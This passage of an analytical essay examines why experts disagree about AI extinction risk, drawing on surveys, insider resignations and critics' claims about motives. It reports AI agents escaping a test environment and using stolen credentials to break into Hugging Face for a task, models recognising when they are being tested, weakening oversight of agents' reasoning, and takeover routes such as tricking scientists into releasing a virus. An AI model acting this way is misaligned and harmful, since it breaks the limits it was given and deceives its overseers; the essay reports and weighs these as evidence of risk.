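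The average ratings of safety researchers and academics differed by only 0.36 points on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but by 1.17 on whether existing methods can produce AGI and by 1.64 on whether an AI could be switched off. One group had only seven people, so the true gap on self-preservation could be larger. If the averages are roughly right, many unworried academics accept something like instrumental convergence, but either don't expect it to matter soon or think somebody could switch the AI off.

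The written comments fit this. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI. Another called today's language models "non-agential", with no motives of their own. A third thought people were wrong to see the danger in rogue AI rather than in slow harms to society, such as fake news and growing inequality. These respondents disagree with the case for catastrophe, and learning more terms wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

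### Why familiarity and concern might go together

Learning the arguments may persuade people to worry. Field prefers this explanation, which is also the most flattering to the worried. But people who already worry may also seek out the arguments, or people may join a community and pick up both its vocabulary and its fears.

Field ran an experiment that bears on persuasion. Participants each received one of four passages at random before rating the nine statements again. One was by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose book Bengio had read before he began to worry. Another came from Bill Joy's essay, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED news story about blocking misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

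Readers found Russell the most convincing, but no passage changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Concern rose slightly overall. Field suggests that coherent world views, and perhaps defensiveness, made people hard to persuade.

The experiment is too weak to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. In a comparison of final ratings alone, the ratings for two passages would have had to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to distinguish an effect from chance, though comparing each person's change would be more sensitive. The participants also rated the same statements twice within a few minutes, and people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. A short excerpt is also a weak way to change someone's mind. About half of the researchers who answered Gates's follow-up reported a lasting effect from a conversation,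 and newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk often raised their estimates within an hour.

Selection must account for some of the link between familiarity and concern, because Field found his seven safety researchers at a fellowship on AI safety. They presumably took the subject seriously before they applied and learned more of its terms once they were there, so their familiarity may be a result of their concern.

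The case for community comes mainly from *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which describes the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper traces the field's ideas to effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously), and the study of existential risk. It then examines four places where members form and pass on their beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

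One paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. Over the same few years, the same people teach her the arguments, become her friends, and influence her choice of career. If she ends up worried, it would be hard for her or anyone else to tell whether the arguments, the friends, or the career caused it.

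The example also undermines the idea that the community simply converts people. The student already cares about the ethics of the technology and joins to find like-minded people, so she selected herself before anybody influenced her. Ahmed and colleagues analyse institutions to describe how a community sustains its ideas. They didn't measure individuals' beliefs before and after joining, so their study makes peer influence plausible but doesn't show how strong it is.

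The Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes her view more starkly, calling the community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". If so, people should become steadily more worried the longer they spend in it. A little evidence points the other way, since the concerned group in the eight-week debate ended slightly less worried, and none of the self-described experts at Harvard raised their estimates. But those people had spent the time listening to the other side, which an inward-looking community wouldn't do.

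People inside the field have raised similar concerns. The post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some notice that they are confused but believe the conclusions anyway. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

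*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, asked participants to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. The request was sensible, but people who have absorbed an opinion from colleagues usually experience it as their own.

The same pressures can keep researchers calm. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argued that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. They weren't defending fears of extinction. But if a reading group can make a student worried, the ordinary laboratories where most AI researchers train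 can presumably have the opposite effect when everyone there treats extinction as science fiction.

A fellowship with more good applicants than places could distinguish between these explanations at little expense by choosing among suitable candidates by lottery. It could ask all of them for their estimates and reasons before the draw and again a year later. If the losers were as worried as the winners, selection would explain most of the link. If the winners became more worried, the cause could be either the arguments or the company, so the organisers could also send some of the losers the full reading list without inviting them to the meetings. They should also ask people to explain instrumental convergence and give the best objection to it, to check whether they had learned the argument or only the term.

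### What researchers mention unprompted

Field gave his respondents statements about catastrophe to react to. More than 4,000 researchers in the University College London survey were instead asked what worried them most, and they rarely mentioned existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the coding, read thousands of answers by hand after automated methods gave disappointing results.

The worried group is somewhat larger in the detailed results than the headline figure of 3%. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, alignment and control in 4.0%, and humanity's loss of agency or meaning in 1.0%. The percentages for all the topics add up to about 137%, so many answers fell under more than one topic. These three may therefore overlap, and together they cover at most 8.4% of respondents.

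In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or something like it at 10% or more. If the two groups of researchers were similar, at least four in five of those who give such an estimate would name something else as their main worry.

Both surveys can be right, because people answer an open question with whatever is most on their minds. That is usually a harm they have seen or expect soon, even if they think extinction would be much worse.

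The comparison is modest evidence that fear does not generally explain researchers' estimates. People whose dread of catastrophe had raised their estimates would probably mention catastrophe when asked what worries them most. However, the two surveys questioned different people, and a small minority of researchers could still be very frightened.

Perceived loss of relevance is hardly better supported as an explanation. Job loss was a common worry (7.1%), but only 0.9% of answers were about the state of AI research, such as complaints that the leading edge is no longer in universities, and 0.6% were about costs, including hardware that only rich organisations can afford. Most people would take the question to be about society and not their own careers, so some who feel overtaken may not have said so. Karanam also found that existential risk came up about equally often in academia and industry.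 If working for a company strongly suppressed this worry, people in industry would probably mention it less.

### How experts weigh risk against benefit

A more direct way to study judgement is to ask people about the risks and benefits of the same developments and see which count for more. *Charting the AI perception gap* (Brauner, Glawe, Liehner and colleagues, *AI & Society*, April 2026) used this method to compare 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, with 1,100 members of the German public. Most of the answers date from early 2023.

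Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years. They said how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. Here are some of the experts' averages, each based on about 25 people.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood | Personal risk | Good or bad |
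|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | 31 | −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 44 | −51 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 78 | −92 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 74 | −63 |
| threatens my professional future | −28 | −13 | −9 |
| improves our health | 69 | −19 | 56 |

The experts thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity within ten years. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who gives a 5% chance would tick the lowest box on a scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". Their risk ratings can't be taken at face value, because they rated the personal risk of AI destroying humanity well below that of AI knowing everything about them. They must have been allowing for how unlikely destruction was, or answering quickly. Half of them finished the whole questionnaire in less than ten minutes.

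Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the benefits experts saw in AI mattered about three times as much to their overall verdicts as the risks they saw. This ratio comes from comparing experts with one another. Those who saw more benefit were much more positive about AI, while those who saw more risk were only a little more negative.

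When Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 developments instead, benefits counted only about 1.6 times as much as risks, and risk mattered nearly as much to experts as to the public. So experts do think riskier developments are worse. But enthusiastic experts seem to differ from unenthusiastic ones mainly in how useful they think AI will be.

People who like something tend to judge it safer and more useful, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Psychologists call this common shortcut the affect heuristic, and it produces a negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In this study the correlation was −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among the experts, which suggests that general liking or dislike influenced the experts' judgements less. Experiments that changed the moods of students and members of the public may therefore overstate how much mood affects AI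 experts.

One sign of possible wishful thinking was that experts who judged the developments more favourably also thought them more likely. The correlation was 0.39, compared with close to zero among the public. Enthusiasm may have raised the experts' expectations, but someone who already expects AI to achieve a lot also has a good reason to enter the field and enjoy it. Part of the correlation also comes from the random selection of developments each expert received, since an expert who happened to get mostly pleasant and likely ones would score high on both measures.

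The questionnaire included statements about threats to one's professional future and about the destruction of humanity, so it offers a rough test of perceived loss of relevance. However, each expert saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so only about five of the 119 experts would have rated both.

### What the public's fears can't show

Members of the public rated AI as riskier, less useful and worse overall than the experts did, and they thought the destruction of humanity considerably more likely. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a similar contrast in the United States between an increasingly apprehensive public and very optimistic AI insiders.

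Studies of the public are therefore a poor guide to why some experts are pessimists. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier analysis of the German public sample, found that perceived risks and benefits together accounted for about 96% of the differences in how favourably people rated the 71 developments, while perceived likelihood had no significant effect. Even a very negative public opinion of AI therefore doesn't show that people expect the outcomes they dislike.

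The same group also measured personality in the public sample. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* lists technology readiness, trust in other people, self-efficacy (confidence in one's own abilities), openness and familiarity with AI. The group instead asked experts about their years of experience, publications, country and field. Brauner and colleagues can therefore compare experts' judgements with the public's, but they can't say whether the more worried experts are also more anxious or less trusting.

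Adding a short anxiety scale would help only if enough experts answered it. If anxiety and P(doom) are correlated among AI experts about as strongly as fear and caution were in earlier studies (0.22 on average), a study would need roughly 160 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting the link. Field had 111 respondents and Brauner and colleagues had 119 experts, while AI Impacts received more than 2,000 replies to its latest survey.

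## Warnings from inside AI companies and the motives attributed to them

Employees of the leading AI companies work most closely with the most capable systems, but AI Impacts' survey team thinks its samples include too few of them. Outsiders mostly learn these employees' views from those who resign, sign letters or post on social media. Critics have attributed employees' warnings about AI to their psychology or to their employers' commercial interests.

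### From the right to warn to Jacob Coxon

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future superintelligent systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had left OpenAI a month earlier because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce them.

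In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They named dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, but gave no probabilities. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously, to drop agreements that forbid criticism, and not to retaliate against people who speak out. If such agreements keep employees quiet, outsiders judging the risk can't treat their silence as a sign of confidence.

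*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter about pacing AI development, has more than 1,100 names, compared with those 13 on the earlier letter. The increase suggests growing alarm, but the two letters asked for different things, and signing is less risky for an employee when hundreds of colleagues also sign. As with the 2023 pause letter, a signature doesn't show a person's P(doom).

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

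In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to race, though he didn't call it fake. Coxon said researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that a company under such pressure has to cut corners. His warning was therefore mostly a forecast, which he couldn't prove with documents as a whistleblower might prove a hidden fact.

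Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

A month later, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni announced that OpenAI had fired them. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the organisation investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents that July. He said in a post that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, which was his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of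 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI replied in a statement that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. But employees who believe the researchers have a new reason to keep quiet, which makes the silence of OpenAI's remaining staff harder to interpret.

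### Commercial motives

According to Fortune (2026), sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Nathan Hamiel, who writes the blog Perilous Tech, explains the reasoning in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026). He argues that an AI able to wipe out humanity must be powerful, that powerful AI is profitable, and that investors will therefore pay for it. He adds that if one company warns of extinction and its rival doesn't, the rival's models look weaker. His evidence is that the companies did not try to contradict Coxon.

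This could explain why a chief executive warns of extinction, but it less naturally explains why a senior employee would say publicly that his company has no plan for its most important problem. The market evidence is also mixed. AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings, but Anthropic made a record stock-market debut in November. The fall may have had other causes, and investors may have bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings, not because of them.

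Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, suggests recruitment as a motive. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, he says doomsday arguments are tempting to the leading companies because they help to "recruit certain types of folks". He gives no hiring data, but if he's right, these companies attract people who already fear AI, and their staff will be fearful whatever they see at work. Coxon partly fits this pattern. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the Wall Street Journal, says he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. A company could test the idea by asking new recruits, before their first day, how likely they think a catastrophe is.

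The journalist Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, explicitly sets aside what executives and their employees believe. She argues that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms AI already causes. Her main evidence is that the executives' warnings came as Americans were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But the warnings also came within days of Coxon's resignation and two months after the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so their timing fits other explanations equally well.

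Lennard's point about distraction doesn't depend on anyone's motive, because warnings could draw attention away from present harms even if everyone who issued them was sincere and right about the danger. To test whether they do, a researcher would have to check whether coverage of those harms, or laws against them, declined as talk of extinction spread. Her argument is about what people should pay attention to and doesn't bear on how likely extinction is.

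### Psychological motives

The Gulf News reporter writes that "some suspect" the worst scenarios have more to do with validating the importance of the companies' work than with reality, but names nobody who thinks so. Guerrero-Saade doesn't mention this wish to matter. His own psychological claim is that these scenarios appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking", but he doesn't say how he would recognise that style except by its conclusions.

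The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions most people cannot understand, and that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". In his view, they imply that AI is so dangerous because it is the product of their special genius.

Ball infers this belief from the way the industry talks, and it fits poorly with Hubinger's statement. If Hubinger were convinced of his colleagues' genius, he would more naturally expect them to solve the problem, but he says they aren't clearly on track to. Ball also mentions that Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave similar warnings. None of them built the systems that the companies now sell, so pride in those products can't be the reason they worried. Ball has a stronger point when he complains that journalists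 hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that people who make a technology know best, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how a civilisation might collapse.

Hamiel's main psychological explanation is that people who promote these fears live in bubbles where they constantly hear more of the same. He thinks they also become captive to an audience that rewards ever more alarming claims. He writes that Coxon is "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". He also blames science fiction, which he thinks makes a robot takeover seem familiar and therefore likely.

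He does offer one relevant fact, that Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field. Hubinger may have become pessimistic there, or he may have joined because he was already worried. Either way, his pessimism may predate his time at Anthropic. Hubinger also worked for the same company as Coxon, so his agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

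Herbert Lin, a senior researcher at Stanford who works on nuclear risk, gave the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg a gentler explanation. He said that programming a computer and seeing it come to life is extremely seductive, as if one had breathed life into a lump of clay, and that the experience tempts people to predict limitless, even catastrophic, progress. This seems plausible as a description of the work, but Yann LeCun has presumably had the experience as often as anyone and is not pessimistic, so it can't be enough to make an expert pessimistic.

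People who warn about AI also explain their colleagues' behavior psychologically. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" inside Anthropic, and that this helps people justify pushing ahead with AI. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that executives may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. She also says that desires influence predictions, and that there are probably many reasons some people take the risk more seriously than others.

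Coxon had at least worked with the people he was describing, though he spent only four months at Anthropic. None of these explanations includes a measurement of the motive it proposes. The critics also overlook the feeling of losing relevance as a possible motive, although some of Anthropic's engineers had told the company they felt replaceable.

### What a sacrifice can show

Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they can keep any of their equity. Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He probably gave up a large sum. Most of his former colleagues had become multimillionaires by the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

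He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he called them "blood money" at Stanford on 9 November but said that he liked money. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, without naming any. So far this is only a promise, and it came after public pressure, so it's weaker evidence of sincerity than his resignation.

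A personal sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be less likely to make it. Suppose that 10% of researchers who truly expected catastrophe would resign two months before a fortune vested, but only 1% of those who were exaggerating for commercial reasons would. Coxon's resignation would then multiply the odds of sincerity by ten.

Coxon's loss from resigning is much weaker evidence that he is right than that he is sincere, because the danger can affect his decision to resign only through his belief in it. Someone who already accepts that he means what he says learns almost nothing more about AI from the size of his loss. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller sacrificed their crops, leaving them in the fields because they wrongly expected Christ to return that October. The prospect of a large loss may give people a reason to check their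 beliefs before acting, which makes their sacrifice slightly better evidence when those beliefs can be checked.

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he wasn't marketing Anthropic. But it doesn't count against Ball's explanation or Hamiel's bubble explanation, since both predict sincere belief. It also doesn't rule out that he wanted to matter, because his post drew more than 115 million views, and some people would give up a lot of money for that much attention. And one employee's sacrifice doesn't show that executives who gave up nothing are sincere.

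The three researchers fired by OpenAI also lost something, but they didn't choose to, so being fired isn't a costly signal in this sense. Their decision to go public afterwards may be one, if it makes other companies less willing to hire them.

### Capability, tendency and containment

People can examine Hubinger's claims even if they can't tell whether he is biased. His estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years depends on what AI systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do, whether people can contain them, and whether a failure would kill everyone. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends judging capability, likelihood and consequence separately. It warns that when people discuss extinction, they judge how likely it is by how severe it would be.

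The July 2026 break-in provides evidence on the first three of these. A swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Chan writes that they did it to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents could get into a real company's computers. People don't have to take a worried employee's word for this, because Hugging Face was the victim and METR, which investigated, is independent of OpenAI, although it needed OpenAI's cooperation. Other researchers can also test whether similar systems have the same skills.

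But causing human extinction would require far greater abilities. Coxon expects them to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He says this could compress decades of research into months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, replies that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. Evidence could prove either man wrong. Coxon's date is close enough to check, and auditors with access to the companies could measure how much AI research the systems do without human help. Newport would be mistaken if scaled-up language models surpassed people in every field.

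The break-in is also evidence about how AI agents tend to behave. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get something useful for a task, which didn't require hating anyone. Crossing a boundary for that purpose resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale. Investigators can examine records of what such agents did and run similar tasks many times to see how often agents cross such boundaries. One incident gives no reliable rate, and it can't show whether a future system would pursue a goal for years against human opposition.

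Coxon says models now routinely recognise when people are testing them and reason about it. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently elsewhere. Researchers can look for this awareness in the reasoning that models write out as they work, but Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI disputes his account of the firing but agrees that the industry needs to preserve this ability. If companies lose it, outsiders will have to trust more of what the companies say about their systems' tendencies.

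The agents escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to contain them. Engineers can find and fix the weakness, then try to make another system escape, but one failure doesn't show that nothing can contain such agents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, points out that nuclear facilities are physically cut off from the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB stick. A report by the research organisation RAND, cited by Gulf News, concluded that AI couldn't at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because of strict safeguards, but that this could change if militaries connect AI to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. People with the right clearance can inspect these safeguards, whatever they think of AI companies.

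Nobody can run the same kind of test on a system more capable than its makers, because no such system exists yet. Hubinger's remark about Anthropic is easier to check, since the company could refute it by publishing a plan that survives expert criticism. But whether the plan would work on a superintelligence would remain partly a matter of judgement until somebody tried it.

### From a failure to extinction

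There is almost no direct evidence for the next step, from a failure of control to the deaths of eight billion people. Hugging Face recovered from the break-in, so the incident can't show how that would happen. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) argues more generally about forecasts that evidence that a system could contribute to a major cyberattack doesn't establish the probability of extinction, and that each step between the two needs its own argument.

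Khlaaf told Vesti.bg that scientific claims must be open to refutation, because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. Coxon conceded on social media that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. Hamiel advises readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen, because he thinks the answer will usually have no details.

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project who used to work at MIRI, says scientists already ask AI assistants which experiments to run, so a much smarter system that wanted to could trick one of them into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggests that an AI might not need a human accomplice, because it could create its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that the biology would be so easy,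 because the order of steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right. He says that if this were easy, making medicines would be too. He adds that instructions for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet laws and supply-chain controls keep the weapons rare.

Parts of this dispute can be tested. Under strict safeguards, researchers can measure whether an AI helps people with harmless laboratory tasks, and governments can check whether suppliers would ship dangerous materials to a suspicious customer. These tests can refute claims that particular routes would lead to disaster.

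Soares thinks that refuting particular routes misses the point, because a system capable of improving itself would find strategies people can't imagine, so they shouldn't expect to list them beforehand. He thinks that if such a system didn't care about people and had any goal that more computers would help it achieve, it would by default remake the world in a way people couldn't survive. Pessimists often compare this to chess, where a beginner facing a far stronger opponent can predict that he will lose but not which moves will beat him.

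The chess analogy is a fair reply to the demand for an exact scenario. But chess players know from thousands of games that the stronger player usually wins, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Chess also has no physical delays that intelligence can't shorten, such as the week a virus culture takes to grow. Xing calls the appeal to an incomprehensible intelligence hand-waving. He accepts it in casual conversation, but says legislation needs a chain of measurable evidence.

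Larsen has tried to meet some of Khlaaf's demand with two detailed scenario reports, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Anyone can check whether the specific developments in a scenario happen. His claim that superintelligence will arrive unless people deliberately stop it is harder to test, because if it doesn't arrive, he could say that somebody's precautions worked.

Khlaaf's standard also creates difficulties for people who aren't worried, because the claim that humans would keep control of a superintelligence is as hard to test in advance as the claim that they wouldn't. Steven Pinker, whose essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, has argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had criticised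 Ted Chiang's diagnosis of technology billionaires, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his own case requires only that newer models are more intelligent than older ones and will at some point surpass people. That addresses whether AI will become more capable than humans, but not how much the time needed for experiments would limit a highly intelligent system.

Alexander then says that since 2019 Pinker has seemed to find it implausible, at each new generation of models, that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. If this is accurate, it's a reason to trust Pinker's instinct about where progress will stop less. It doesn't refute his argument about experiments, just as Hubinger's time at MIRI doesn't refute the argument about goals.

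### The final probability

Hubinger presented his figure as a personal view. As with the extinction estimates from the 2022 tournament, humanity's survival would hardly test it.

An expert who publishes an estimate for each step gives listeners more to check. Davila Montenegro warns that simply multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are linked. One remedy is to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened.

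| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Worried expert | Unworried expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses human abilities within ten years | 60% | 60% |
| It pursues goals that people didn't intend | 60% | 60% |
| People fail to contain or correct it | 60% | 10% |
| The failure kills everyone within the decade | 50% | 2% |
| All four happen | 10.8% | 0.07% |

These two experts agree about what AI will be able and inclined to do, yet one thinks extinction is 150 times as likely as the other does. All of their disagreement comes from the two steps for which today's systems provide the least direct evidence. Fear, colleagues or a wish to feel important can most easily influence estimates of those steps, and so can a wish to keep building AI with a clear conscience.

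Suppose fear raised the worried expert's last two estimates by ten percentage points each. Without it, they would have been 50% and 40%, and her total would have been 7.2% instead of 10.8%. Now suppose the unworried expert's desire to see himself as someone who builds beneficial things lowered his last two estimates by the same amount. Without that bias, they would have been 20% and 12%, and his total would have been about 0.9%. Fear would then have made her total one and a half times as high, and his bias would have cut his to about a twelfth. Her error would still be larger in percentage points.
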